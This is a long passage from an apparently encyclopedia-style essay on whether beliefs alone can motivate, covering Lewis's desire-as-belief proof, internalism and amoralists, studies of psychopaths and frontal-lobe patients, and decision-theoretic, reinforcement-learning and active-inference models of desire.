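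Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it too easy. If we may choose a new proposition every time her credences change, any proposition with the right credence will match her desire. If she is 0.6 sure that it will rain tomorrow, her credence in rain matches her desire to return the wallet, but nobody would say that her desire is a belief about rain.

Hájek and Pettit answer that some well-known moral theories make the meaning of "good" or "right" vary in a principled way. According to one kind of subjectivism, "that is good" means the speaker approves of it. Some consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, hold that the right act is the one that maximises expected goodness according to the agent's own credences. When those credences change, the content of the claim that an act is right changes too, and the proof no longer applies.

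Subjectivism has a familiar problem explaining disagreement. If the woman says returning the wallet is good and her brother says it is not, she reports her approval and he reports his disapproval, so both may be right. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume their minds work alike can take such a difference as a sign that one of them has gone wrong, which gives them something to argue about.

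Even if this reply succeeds, the view offers little to most anti-Humeans. The belief that matches the woman's desire would be about her own approval, whereas Nagel and McDowell thought that a belief about the owner's need could move her. Hájek and Pettit concede that their proposal may not conflict with the spirit of Hume's view, since he presumably wanted to separate desires from beliefs about a world that does not depend on desire.

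### Whether learning A changes its desirability

The proof's second step is the assumption, which decision theorists call Invariance, that V(A) stays the same when a person learns A. Stefánsson notes in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that several well-known philosophers have held it. A related proof by Arló Costa, Collins and Levi, in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* (1995), also depends on it.

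Bradley and Stefánsson argue that Invariance contradicts the usual understanding of Jeffrey's theory, in which V(A) measures how welcome the *news* of A would be. A tautology such as "it will rain or it won't" is never news, so its desirability is constant and, by convention, zero. As a person becomes more confident of A, V(A) moves closer to zero, reaching it when she is certain. People who are almost sure they will survive the day are not excited to hear that they will, although the opposite news would devastate them. In the same way, the woman would pay nothing to get the wallet to its owner if she knew that he already had it.

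This is a reasonable way to measure desire, but it fits badly with the thesis it is meant to defend. If V(A) falls to neutral when the woman learns that the man has his wallet, her credence that his having it is good must also fall. Yet she has learned nothing that gives her reason to doubt that it is good. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that only the numbers change, and that the ranking of worlds from better to worse can stay fixed. That makes sense for degrees of goodness, which need a zero point, as temperatures do. But a credence of 0.9 that something is good is a degree of confidence, and moving the zero point on a scale of goodness should not make her less confident. If we instead keep the value of each complete outcome fixed, as the proof does, Invariance holds and the proof succeeds.

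Lewis also defended Invariance directly, by considering possibilities so specific that they settle even what is good. In one, pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer horribly for ever. Lewis said he would have to value this possibility highly, however sure he was that pain is not in fact good. The description of such a possibility fixes its value, so learning something cannot change that value. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a description would have to specify whether its own truth is good, and that anti-Humeans need not accept propositions that evaluate themselves.

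Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, avoid such propositions by building each possibility out of a set of facts and a separate set of evaluations. If a person's credences about the facts are independent of her credences about the evaluations, learning a fact never changes her credence in a purely evaluative proposition. Lewis's thesis and Invariance can then both be true of her, as long as A is a factual proposition, A* is purely evaluative and she learns only facts.

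These conditions exclude the case of the police officer, because the man's receiving the wallet is evidence that it was good for him to have it. Bradley and List think we should give up Invariance in such cases, since it is not surprising that learning A changes our view of A when A is evidence about its own goodness. They find the thesis most plausible for *complete* descriptions of the facts, which would include details such as whether the man stole the wallet, but people usually want things they can describe only in part.

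Bradley and Stefánsson do not defend the simple equation V(A) = C(A*) either, and they offer an objection that does not rely on Invariance. Suppose two equally dear friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat and will drown unless someone helps. You are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and you find saving both about twice as desirable. If your credence that saving Ann is good is 0.9, the equation implies that your credence that saving both is good should be about 1.8, which is impossible. If your credence that saving both is good is instead 0.95, then saving both is only slightly more desirable than saving Ann, and once you had saved her you would have little reason to save Bob. With six friends in the water, all equally worth saving, your credence that it would be good to save any one of them could be no higher than a sixth.

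Here, "twice as desirable" means that you are indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both friends or neither. A defender could deny that this preference can be rational, but that is hard to believe. The example shows that even a confident belief that something is good does not measure how good it is. It therefore also counts against versions of Hájek and Pettit's proposal that recognise only good and not good. The versions that Bradley and Stefánsson prefer allow many degrees of goodness, but they also allow the content of claims about goodness to change as a person learns.

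Campbell accepts Invariance for the sake of argument but objects that the table treats A and A* as independent propositions. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially good for H to be true and not good for it to be false, so according to the thesis V(H) is 1 and V(not-H) is 0. From this and the averaging rule, Campbell derives that C(A*) always equals C(H given A). If so, the woman's credence in A* is her credence that things will be good if the man gets the wallet back. Supposing again that he gets it back does not change that credence, so C(A*) and C(A* given A) must be equal.

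But Lewis had argued in 1976 that, except in trivial cases, no proposition can have a probability that always equals a conditional probability like this. If he was right, Campbell's derivation gives a new argument against the thesis instead of saving it. Campbell replies that this would be a different argument from the one he set out to refute, and that Lewis's 1976 result is controversial. He could avoid that result by denying that A* is an ordinary proposition. "It would be good if he got the wallet back" might work more like a bet that becomes void if the man never gets it back. But then the woman's attitude to it is less clearly a belief in the ordinary sense, and the thesis says her desire should match such a belief.

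### Causal decision theory

Jeffrey's theory treats an act as evidence about how things will turn out, while causal decision theory considers only what the act would bring about. The two differ on Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box alone or together with a second box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if he expected you to take only that box, and nothing if he expected you to take both. Taking only the closed box would be good news, because it suggests that the million is there. But the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, so taking both gets you a thousand dollars more either way.

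Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that anti-Humeans could escape the proof by adopting a version of causal decision theory, which measures an act's desirability by what it would bring about. In Newcomb's problem, learning that you will take both boxes can then make taking them less desirable, because you become confident that the closed box is empty. The proof's second step therefore fails.

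Lewis was a causal decision theorist about which act to *choose*, but he thought Jeffrey's theory gave the better measure of desire. Williams offers some support for this by pointing out that someone who woke up the next day having forgotten her choice would probably hope she had taken only one box. But it is odd to say that she wanted most of all to take one box, could easily have done so, and was rational to take both.

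Williams argues that changing the measure of desire does not avoid the problem. In two standard formulations of causal decision theory, Lewis's proof still applies to unusually well-informed people, because for them the causal measure reduces to ordinary conditional probabilities. In one formulation, this happens when a person knows the objective chances, and in the other, when she is certain how outcomes depend on what she does.

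James Joyce defends a formulation that allows a consistent version of the thesis, in which A* means that if A were true, things would be good. Williams thinks that following it would lead to terrible choices. Suppose the devil invites you to flip a coin many times. If every flip lands heads, you go to hell, and otherwise you get two sweets. If you refuse to play, you get one. On some theories of "if" statements about what would happen, you can be certain that the coins would not all land heads, although there is a tiny chance that they will. If you followed Joyce's formulation, you would then ignore the possibility of hell and play for the extra sweet. This objection depends on those theories, but Williams expects similar trouble whenever such judgements differ from the chances. The example of Ann and Bob applies to the causal versions too, because saving both friends would still bring about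 roughly twice as much good.

### The views that the proof affects

Graham Oddie wrote that Lewis's 1988 result, if sound, would come as close as any argument could to refuting realism about value. Hájek and Pettit disagree, and a realist can reasonably say that some things are good without claiming that rational desires match the probability of their goodness. The proof also counts against views other than anti-Humeanism. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that A* could just as well mean that A would satisfy one's own considered desires. Someone who thinks that value depends on desire might want rational people's desires to match their belief in A*, and the same mathematics would apply.

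Smith, a Humean, also allowed that reason might require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs, so long as the two remain distinct states. If the proof is sound, no such requirement can take the form of Lewis's equation. Lewis's extension of the proof to degrees of goodness also challenges theories such as Gregory's, which tie the strength of a desire to how much weight the agent believes a reason has, unless their defenders adopt one of the replies above.

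Most other anti-Humean views, including those of Nagel, McDowell and Dancy, do not imply anything like the equation. Byrne and Hájek suggest that anti-Humeans could also say that the proof applies only to extremely idealised agents, or that decision theory cannot express their view. The woman at the bus stop might be 0.9 sure that she should return the wallet, and this judgement might make her want to return it. Lewis's proof does not rule this out, since the judgement could produce the desire without fixing its strength at 0.9.

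## Cases where people judge but are not moved

Lewis asked how strongly a rational person should want what she believes to be good. Actual people often want what they believe to be good much less than they think they should, and some seem not to want it at all. How much these cases count against a theory depends on what the theory claims.

Many philosophers accept *motivational internalism*, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. A single person who made such a judgement and had no motivation to act on it would refute this view. Weakness of will is usually compatible with it, because a woman who keeps a wallet against her own judgement usually feels some pull to return it. Her behaviour does conflict with Socrates' view that people always do what they believe best. Aristotle and the voluntarists expect such cases, since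 Aristotle thinks that appetite can defeat a wish and the voluntarists think that a person can choose against her judgement.

Other philosophers claim only that judgements *can* move people. Nagel's account requires only that some beliefs produce desires, and Gregory accepts that desires do not always motivate. Swartzer (2015), in *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression*, states a similarly modest claim, that a person's moral outlook is sometimes the ultimate source of her motivation. Cases where people judge but are not moved would not refute this claim. Yet if moral judgements are beliefs, the claim, if true, would refute the Humean theory that the ultimate source is always a desire. Such cases can therefore refute internalism but cannot establish the Humean theory. That theory would be false if even one person were moved by a belief without the help of an earlier desire.

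### Depression

Michael Stocker wrote in 1979 that tiredness, despair or a sense of futility can take away people's desire to seek what is good, although they see as much good to be done as before. Alfred Mele later imagined a woman named Eve, who suddenly loses her husband and children. She still believes she has a duty to look after her sick uncle, but she is too depressed to have any motivation to do it.

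If Eve is possible, the simple form of internalism is false. Many internalists therefore say only that moral judgements motivate rational people, and that severe depression interferes with rationality. Adina Roskies objected in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003) that this makes internalism too weak to be interesting. If being rational includes wanting to do what one judges best, the claim is true by definition. An internalist could instead define rationality differently, perhaps as the ability to follow an argument and plan a week, but Eve might be able to do both and still stay in bed.

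Humeans often treat Eve's case as evidence for their view. She has kept her belief but lost her motivation, so they infer, as Smith did in his objection to besires, that the motivation came from a separate state. Swartzer replies that the same test would rule out desires as sources of motivation. Suppose Eve still wants her uncle to be comfortable. She cries when she hears that he has fallen and is relieved when a neighbour calls on him, but she does not go herself. If a state that can exist without motivating is never a source of motivation, her desire is not one either. A Humean may answer that depression prevents the desire from having its normal effect, but an anti-Humean can say the same about the belief.

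A Humean could insist instead that Eve no longer has the desire. This may be true of many depressed people, who take no pleasure in anything and so lack several of the signs Sinhababu uses to identify desires. But the argument works only if this is true of everyone whom depression leaves unmoved, and an invented patient is no evidence that it is.

### Whether the amoralist really judges

Unlike Eve, who is ill and once cared about her uncle, an amoralist is healthy and may never have cared about doing right. Internalists usually reply that he does not really make moral judgements. R. M. Hare suggested that he uses moral words in inverted commas, so that "wrong" means only what other people call wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a lighter sentence, tells the judge in a remorseful voice that he knows he did wrong.

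Some people do make moral claims without meaning them. But if internalists' only evidence that the amoralist doesn't mean what he says is that he is unmoved, they are assuming internalism in order to defend it. They need some other sign that the judgement is missing, and several have looked for one in psychopaths, who are often intelligent but show little guilt or empathy.

Confusing morality with convention may be a sign that someone lacks moral understanding. From about the age of three, children begin to see that hitting someone would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine with the teacher's permission. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopaths in secure hospitals with ten other inmates. The psychopaths treated the two kinds of rule alike, and they mentioned the victim's welfare less often when explaining why an act was wrong.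 Some philosophers concluded that psychopaths do not understand moral concepts. But the psychopaths had treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs, and Blair suspected that they wanted to appear reformed.

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues removed this incentive in 2012. They told 109 offenders that society considers exactly half the acts on a list wrong even where no rule forbids them, and asked the offenders to pick out those acts. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders did. In 2014 the same group reported that psychopaths among 139 participants could also tell the two kinds of wrong apart. These results count against the claim that psychopaths cannot draw the distinction, but they don't answer Hare, because someone who knew only what other people call wrong would pass the 2012 test.

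The studies that ask people for their own opinions give a mixed picture:

- Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 students both whether it would be acceptable to harm one person to save several and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were readier to say that they would do it, but no readier to call it acceptable.
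- *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) looked for the same pattern in criminal offenders and found no meaningful link between their total psychopathy scores and their moral decisions, although particular components of psychopathy did predict some of them.
- *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a study in which some American online workers said what they personally found acceptable and others said what society would accept. People high in psychopathy seemed to differ from the rest both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.
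- *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything. When the researchers asked separately about causing emotional distress, psychopathic traits did affect the judgements.

Tassy's study of students comes closest to separating judgement from motivation, but the students only predicted what they would do in imaginary emergencies. None of these studies identifies a person who shares everyone else's moral judgements but has no motivation at all to act on them.

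Some researchers have asked ordinary people whether an amoralist makes moral judgements. Shaun Nichols told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopath who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but does not care, and 85 per cent said John really understood this. When Gunnar Björnsson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 93 people, 48 per cent said so. Björnsson's group also wrote longer stories about Anna, who does something that she classifies as wrong. When Anna struggled with herself first, 80 per cent said she believed it was wrong. The figure was 70 per cent when depression had taken away her motivation, 46 per cent when she was a psychopath, and 36 per cent when the story gave no reason for her indifference.

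Depression was the only explanation for Anna's lack of motivation that led most people to say she believed the act was wrong. Internalists who make an exception for irrational people would predict roughly this result, if depression makes people irrational and psychopathy does not. The result is evidence about when people are willing to say that someone believes an act is wrong, which may not match when someone actually believes it.

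### Patients with frontal brain damage

Roskies thought she had found real people who make moral judgements but are not moved by them. They grew up normally and later suffered damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Because they learned moral concepts before the injury, their moral statements are harder to dismiss as lip service.

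The best-known case is a patient called EVR. At 35 he was a successful professional, happily married with two children. In 1975 surgeons removed a tumour and, with it, part of his frontal cortex. He soon entered disastrous business ventures, went bankrupt, divorced twice and could not keep a job. Yet when Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested him on moral and social problems, he reasoned normally. Damasio's group also found that patients like EVR lacked the usual skin-conductance response, a slight increase in sweating, when they saw emotionally charged pictures. Roskies took this as a sign that their moral judgements no longer motivated them.

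Michael Cholbi replied that the patients may not hold the moral beliefs they voice. A person can work out that if enslaving people is wrong then so is selling them, without believing that either is wrong. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answered that the patients could not use this kind of reasoning to decide whether selling people is wrong, yet when asked they give the same answer as everyone else.

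Cholbi also argued that people who believe something characteristically behave as if they do, and the patients don't. Roskies pointed out that "characteristically" is ambiguous. If it means that everyone with a moral belief has the matching motivation, Cholbi has assumed internalism, but if it means that most people do, the patients may be exceptions. She compared them with people who have damage to the hippocampus, who struggle to form new memories but still believe the old ones they recount. In her view, people need the ventromedial cortex both to acquire moral concepts and to connect moral thinking with the systems that produce emotion and action, so damage in adulthood breaks that connection but leaves the beliefs in place.

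This is a good answer to Cholbi, but the evidence that the patients have no motivation is much weaker than the evidence that they have moral beliefs. Yang doubts that skin conductance measures motivation at all, and people can help a neighbour without sweating. The tests of moral reasoning mostly concerned imaginary cases, so they do not show whether EVR thought, on a given morning, that he ought to go to work. Such patients' judgements are also not entirely normal. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues found that, in the most distressing dilemmas, six of them were unusually willing to approve of harming one person to save others.

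EVR also ruined his own finances, and he presumably still wanted money. If his conduct shows that moral beliefs have no motivating force of their own, it seems to show the same about the desire for money. Swartzer makes the same point about depression, and it means Humeans cannot use EVR as evidence for their view.

More recently, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) measured motivation directly in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*. They compared 25 patients with ventromedial damage, 15 with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. On each trial, participants could rest for one credit or squeeze a handle, at 30 to 70 per cent of their full strength, for between two and ten credits. They earned money from these credits for themselves on some trials and for a stranger on others. When the money was for themselves, the ventromedial patients chose to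 work about as often as the others. When it was for the stranger, they worked less often, squeezed less hard and earned less than both other groups.

The damage weakened the patients' motivation to help but did not eliminate it. Across both kinds of trial, patients accepted 81 per cent of the easiest offers, against 92 per cent for healthy people, and both groups accepted a little under two-thirds of the hardest. Internalists claim only that moral judgement brings some motivation, so these averages do not refute them. The philosopher Stephanie Leary had already suggested that such patients make less confident moral judgements and therefore have weaker motivation. Researchers could test this by asking participants before each trial whether they ought to work for the stranger, and how sure they are. A patient who was as sure as anyone else that they ought to help, but never tried to, would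 be the counterexample that Roskies needs.

### When the judgement changes

Such failures are striking because motivation usually follows judgement closely. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones thinks abortion is wrong and protests outside a clinic until Thomson convinces her that it is permissible. We would expect her to stop going, unless she is weak-willed or depressed. Smith argues that internalists can explain such changes in motivation by the nature of moral judgement. Externalists, who deny that moral judgements necessarily motivate, have to explain them by a desire that stays the same while Jones's opinions change. Smith thinks this could only be a desire to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be.

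Smith objects to the view that a good person's only basic motive is to do whatever is right. *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do* (May 2013) recounts his example of a man who becomes a utilitarian and helps strangers as much as his own family. Later the man decides that he may favour his family, and his behaviour changes back. On the view Smith rejects, the man helps his family merely as a means to doing what is right. Smith calls this a fetish, because a good person cares about his family directly.

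Sigrún Svavarsdóttir answers that a person can care about both. A desire to be moral may help Jones get from judging that she should do something to wanting to do it, and the new desire can then last without the first. Smith's objection is also about what good people are like, but the question here is what moves actual people, good or not. It is also not strange to want to do right before knowing what is right. The woman with the wallet might wonder whether to take it to the owner or to the police, and want to do whichever she should.

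Motivation usually follows judgement, but not always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has worked for twenty years to help the sick and poor. She decides that she has done enough and loses her motivation, but she still judges that she ought to help, and she is neither depressed nor insincere. Some internalists now say that a moral judgement need only be connected with other moral judgements that do motivate, such as her earlier ones. This view allows for her case because it concedes that her present judgement may not move her at all.

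The best test of the rule would be to change people's moral opinions and then watch what they do. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer came close to this in 2020. They assigned 1,332 students to a class on the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Afterwards, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, against 29 per cent of the charity group. Among the 495 students whose campus restaurant receipts they obtained, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. But the students could also watch a video, and the researchers could not tell which part of the teaching had worked. Some students may have felt sorry for the animals, and a Humean would add that many students already cared about animals.

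### Wanting, liking and reward

Neuroscientists have found that even states as close as wanting and enjoying something can occur separately. Kent Berridge measures how much rats like a taste from their facial expressions, since rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter things. He and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the parts of rats' brains that process rewards. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues, so they liked it without wanting it.

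Mike Robinson and Berridge produced the opposite result in 2013. A metal lever appeared just before rats received a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies need salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed up and gnawed it, before they had tasted salt in their new condition. They wanted something they had only ever found disgusting. Berridge thinks addiction works similarly, and that the sight of a drug can make addicts want it intensely when they no longer much enjoy it and judge that they should leave it alone. He distinguishes this cue-triggered wanting from the goals people consciously hold and can explain.

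The addict is a problem for Gregory, though he could treat the craving as a mere attraction and not a desire, as he might with the woman who longs to drink paint. Sinhababu faces a milder difficulty because he describes desire as one state that both motivates and pleases, though he means pleasure at the prospect of getting something, not pleasure in having it. Berridge's results show that people can want things without judging them good, which nearly everyone outside the Socratic tradition accepts. They do not show that judging something good never produces a desire for it.

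Timothy Schroeder uses research on reward to argue more directly about how people come to act. He thinks a person wants for its own sake whatever her brain's reward system treats as a reward. This system affects what she learns, what pleases her and which movements she makes. With Roskies and Nichols, Schroeder compared several theories of moral motivation with standard neuroscience. They concluded that the evidence fits Hume and Aristotle better than Kant, because thinking does not seem to control moral behaviour independently of desire. The movements that bypass the reward system are habits and the tics of Tourette's syndrome, which are poor models of acting on principle.

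### Which came first

May points out the limits of this argument in *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012). Even if the reward system is the seat of desire and normal action always passes through it, this shows only that a desire comes before the *action*. Many anti-Humeans agree, since they think the woman's judgement made her want to return the wallet. The dispute is over whether some desire had to be there before the judgement, and her reward system would be active on the way to the owner's door either way.

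Stephen Darwall's example of Roberta concerns this earlier stage. Roberta grows up in comfort, sees a film at university about the hardships of textile workers, and comes to believe that she ought to help. Because of this belief, she gives a few hours a week to promoting a boycott. Darwall says that she need not have had any earlier desire that the boycott serves. Sinhababu replies that her shock at the film is evidence that she already wanted people not to suffer. May answers that we can stipulate that her belief led her to help, and that Humeans need to give a reason to think that an earlier desire must have been at work too. But Sinhababu's claim is about actual human beings, so he can accept that the fictional story is coherent and still deny that anyone is like Roberta.

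An experiment on real people would have to show more than which state came first, because a desire can exist beforehand and contribute nothing. Researchers could start from the class on eating meat and measure beforehand how much each student cares about animals and about doing right in general, through signs such as anxiety at the thought of doing wrong. Some students would then read an argument with no pictures or stories, and others would watch a film with no argument. If the Humeans are right, the argument should change what students buy only if they already had a desire that buying less meat would serve. If beliefs can produce new desires by themselves, some students who cared about neither animals nor doing right should also buy less meat once the argument has convinced them.

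A Humean could say that those students had a general desire to do right that the researchers missed. May warns against counting every disposition to move from one state to another as a desire, and the experiment could distinguish a desire to do right from a mere disposition to want whatever one judges right. Someone with the desire has a motive to find out what is right, while someone with only the disposition has no such motive until she has made the judgement. Researchers could therefore offer the students a chance to learn, for a small fee, which campus restaurants buy from factory farms. Some people who would hate to do wrong prefer not to know, but the offer should at least make them uneasy. A Humean would find it very hard to explain students who ignored the offer without unease but still changed restaurants once told the answer.

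## Whether an agent's beliefs and values can be separated

To run the experiment on campus restaurants, researchers would have to measure what students want separately from what they believe. Many decision theorists have hoped to work out both from people's choices using expected utility theory, which, like Jeffrey's theory, weights values by probabilities. For each option, a person multiplies the utility of its outcome in each possible state of the world, which is how much she wants that outcome, by the probability she gives that state, and adds the results. She then picks the option with the highest total. Since probability stands for belief and utility for desire, the theory looks like a mathematical version of Hume's account.

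### What choices reveal

Suppose the woman with the wallet thinks the probability that its owner is at home is 0.5. For her, going to his house has a utility of 4 if he is in and 2 if he is out, because she would then have to leave the wallet with a neighbour. Her sister thinks the probability that he is in is 0.8. But the sister would rather deal with the neighbour, so for her the trip has a utility of 2.5 if the owner is in and 5 if he is out.

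| | Owner in | Owner out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 3 |
| Her sister | 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 3 |

If the sister valued each outcome 0.625 times as much as the woman does when the owner is in, and 2.5 times as much when he is out, their scores would match for every other option too, and they would always make the same choices. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows that if one set of probabilities explains a person's choices, any other set explains them equally well with suitably adjusted utilities, provided that neither set gives any state a probability of zero.

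Watching the sisters respond to evidence doesn't help tell them apart. Suppose both hear a radio in the house, which they are twice as likely to hear if the owner is in. The woman's probability that he is in rises to 0.67 and her sister's to 0.89. The woman's products for the trip become 2.67 and 0.67, while her sister's become 2.22 and 0.56. Each of the woman's products is 1.2 times her sister's, and the same is true for every other option, so they still rank the options in the same order.

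Decision theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that utility is *state-independent*, meaning that an outcome is worth the same to a person whatever state the world is in. If £10 is worth as much to the sister when the owner is in as when he is out, and she does not mind which of the two she bets on to win it, she must think them equally likely. In that case, it was a mistake to describe her as 0.8 sure that he is in. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, only one set of probabilities fits them. But this holds only if utility is state-independent, and a person's choices cannot confirm that it is. The sister makes the same choices as the woman, so she satisfies Savage's conditions whenever the woman does.

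The assumption can be hard to apply. Baccelli adapts an example from the statistician Mark Schervish and colleagues, here simplified so that utility is proportional to money. A pound will buy one dollar if a certain event happens and half a dollar if it doesn't. A man is indifferent between winning £10 if the event happens and winning £10 if it doesn't. If a pound is worth the same to him either way, he must give the event a probability of a half. But the prizes are worth $10 and $5, so if a *dollar* is worth the same to him either way, the probability must be a third. His bets don't show which currency has constant value to him.

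If the woman could phone ahead to make it more likely that the owner was in, her decision whether to phone would be further evidence of what she believed and wanted. Baccelli proves that a person's choices would reveal her probabilities if she had enough influence over events, although he has to assume that the way her utilities depend on the state is the same whichever option she takes. He also shows that the choices of people who break the rules of expected utility can sometimes reveal their probabilities without any such influence. For example, a cautious person might consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. However, the probabilities used to describe her may then reflect her dislike of uncertainty as well as her beliefs.

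None of this shows that the sisters have the same beliefs. In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg argue that preferences alone do not determine what is in someone's mind. A cash machine behaves like a tireless bank clerk but is not one. If Sherlock Holmes kept all his preferences but acquired Moriarty's beliefs and desires, someone using Savage's theorem would still attribute Holmes's old beliefs and desires to him. They add that beliefs also affect things other than choice, such as fear and anger. The woman's sister should be more surprised than the woman if nobody answers the door. Researchers could also ask each of them how likely she thinks it is that the owner is in.

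Meacham and Weisberg also object to treating utility as a measure of whatever moves people. If the woman keeps the wallet against her judgement, a defender of this view can say that she maximised her expected utility, but only by counting a momentary temptation as part of what she values. The formula then gives Humeans little support, because a utility might stand for a craving, a calm passion or a judgement that something is good. Anti-Humeans can use the same formula and claim that reasoning sometimes supplies the utilities.

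### Values that learning corrects

The sisters' choices might be easier to explain if we knew what mechanism produced them. One well-studied candidate is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions. Haas illustrates this in *Reinforcement learning* with a baby plover that learns to survive by hopping around in its environment. Computer scientists use reinforcement learning to train programs, and neuroscientists have found that some dopamine cells in the brain respond in a similar way.

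A simple learner stores an estimate of how much reward each action will bring. After acting, it compares the reward with its estimate. The difference is the *prediction error*, and the learner moves its estimate by some fraction of the error. Suppose a program can press one of two buttons. Its estimate is 4 for the left button and 5 for the right, so it usually presses the right one. It occasionally tries the other, and this time the left button brings a reward of 10. If the fraction is a half, the update is:

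new estimate = 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 7

The program will now usually press the left button. When rewards come later, it compares its old estimate with the immediate reward plus its estimate of what will follow.

The estimate resembles a belief, because it was too low and the program corrected it. It also resembles a desire, because raising it was enough to change what the program does, so it may look like a besire, a single state that is both belief and desire. A Humean will answer that it is only a belief about how to get reward, and that the desire is for reward itself. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, similarly propose that we can think of every goal as maximising the total of some reward signal.

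But it is hard to find a desire for reward in such a simple program. If engineers disconnected the reward and stopped all further updates, the program would keep pressing the left button, using only its estimates and a rule that selects the action with the highest estimate. A Humean could call the rule a desire, but then any system in which a belief led to action would count as having a desire, since some rule must connect the two. If the rule is not a desire, the estimate seems to produce the action without one. An anti-Humean should be cautious about this result too, because it is doubtful that a number attached to a button amounts to a belief that pressing it is good.

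More complicated learners store the two kinds of information separately. They have a model of what their actions lead to, such as a 0.9 chance that opening the fridge will lead to chocolate, and a separate number for how desirable chocolate is. They choose by searching the model for actions that lead to desirable outcomes. According to Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, artificial learners that search ahead in this way can do something we could reasonably call acting for reasons, while simpler learners meet plausible conditions only for minimal agency.

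Psychologists can test which kind of learning an animal relies on. In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever, let the rats eat some pellets, and gave them an injection that made them ill, which put them off the pellets. When the lever returned, rats with moderate training pressed it less, although pressing it had never made them ill. They seem to have combined what they knew about the lever with their new dislike of the pellets. But Adams found that rats with much more training pressed about as often as before, as if relying on old estimates. If so, the same animal may act on separate beliefs and desires when a task is new, and on something that combines them once the task is a habit.

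Even where a learner has a separate number for desirability, something has to determine that number. An engineer sets a program's reward, but Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, ask what sets it for animals. They discuss theories in which animals track the difference between their current internal state and a desired one. This works well for hunger, but people also want things such as a proof of the Goldbach conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. One proposal is that people find it rewarding to satisfy goals they have acquired. De Font Reaulx objects that this leads to a regress, because if people acquire new goals by learning, that learning needs an earlier goal to aim at. A Humean could stop the regress by appealing to desires that evolution provided.

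*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a model-based learner as something like an agent with desires and a little demon that manipulates those desires. The comparison helps to separate what a learner wants from the reward that trained it. A girl whose parents praise her for returning lost things may come to want to return them even when nobody is there to praise her. This new desire need not be a means to getting praise. But praise would have trained her to have it, not given her premises to reason from, so the case does not show that reasoning can produce a desire.

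Values may also influence how an agent divides up the possibilities. *Locating values in the space of possibilities* describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She now denies that rules such as keeping dairy and meat apart matter, but someone like her might still notice at once which knife had cut the cheese. The article argues that the values of people and other animals lie partly in such distinctions, as well as in rewards and expected values. A learner that treated all knives as the same could not prefer one to another. But the distinction does not determine which knife Masha will prefer, or whether she will care. To have a preference, she also needs something more like a desire.

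### Preferences written as expectations

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues developed, describes action without a separate quantity for reward. The agent has a model that assigns probabilities to what it will observe, with high probabilities for observations typical of the conditions in which it normally lives. A fish, for example, expects to be in water. If it finds itself on a riverbank, it can make its observations match its expectations by flapping back into the water.

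As a simplified example, suppose the woman's model gives a probability of 0.9 to seeing the owner with his wallet and 0.1 to seeing him without it. She predicts a 0.8 chance that he will have it if she walks to his house and a 0.05 chance if she stays at the bus stop. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, is 0.04 for walking and 1.99 for staying. She therefore walks, because the probabilities she predicts for walking are much closer to those in her model. In the full theory, agents also favour actions that will tell them more about the world.

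Friston and others have presented active inference as a way of explaining behaviour by beliefs alone. Critics reply that it only gives desires a new name. They point out that a creature that cared only about accurate prediction could shut itself in a dark room, where nothing would surprise it. Friston answers that creatures like us do not expect to spend our lives in dark rooms, because we have built-in expectations of food, company and light. The philosopher Colin Klein and others doubt that this explains motivation without assuming it.

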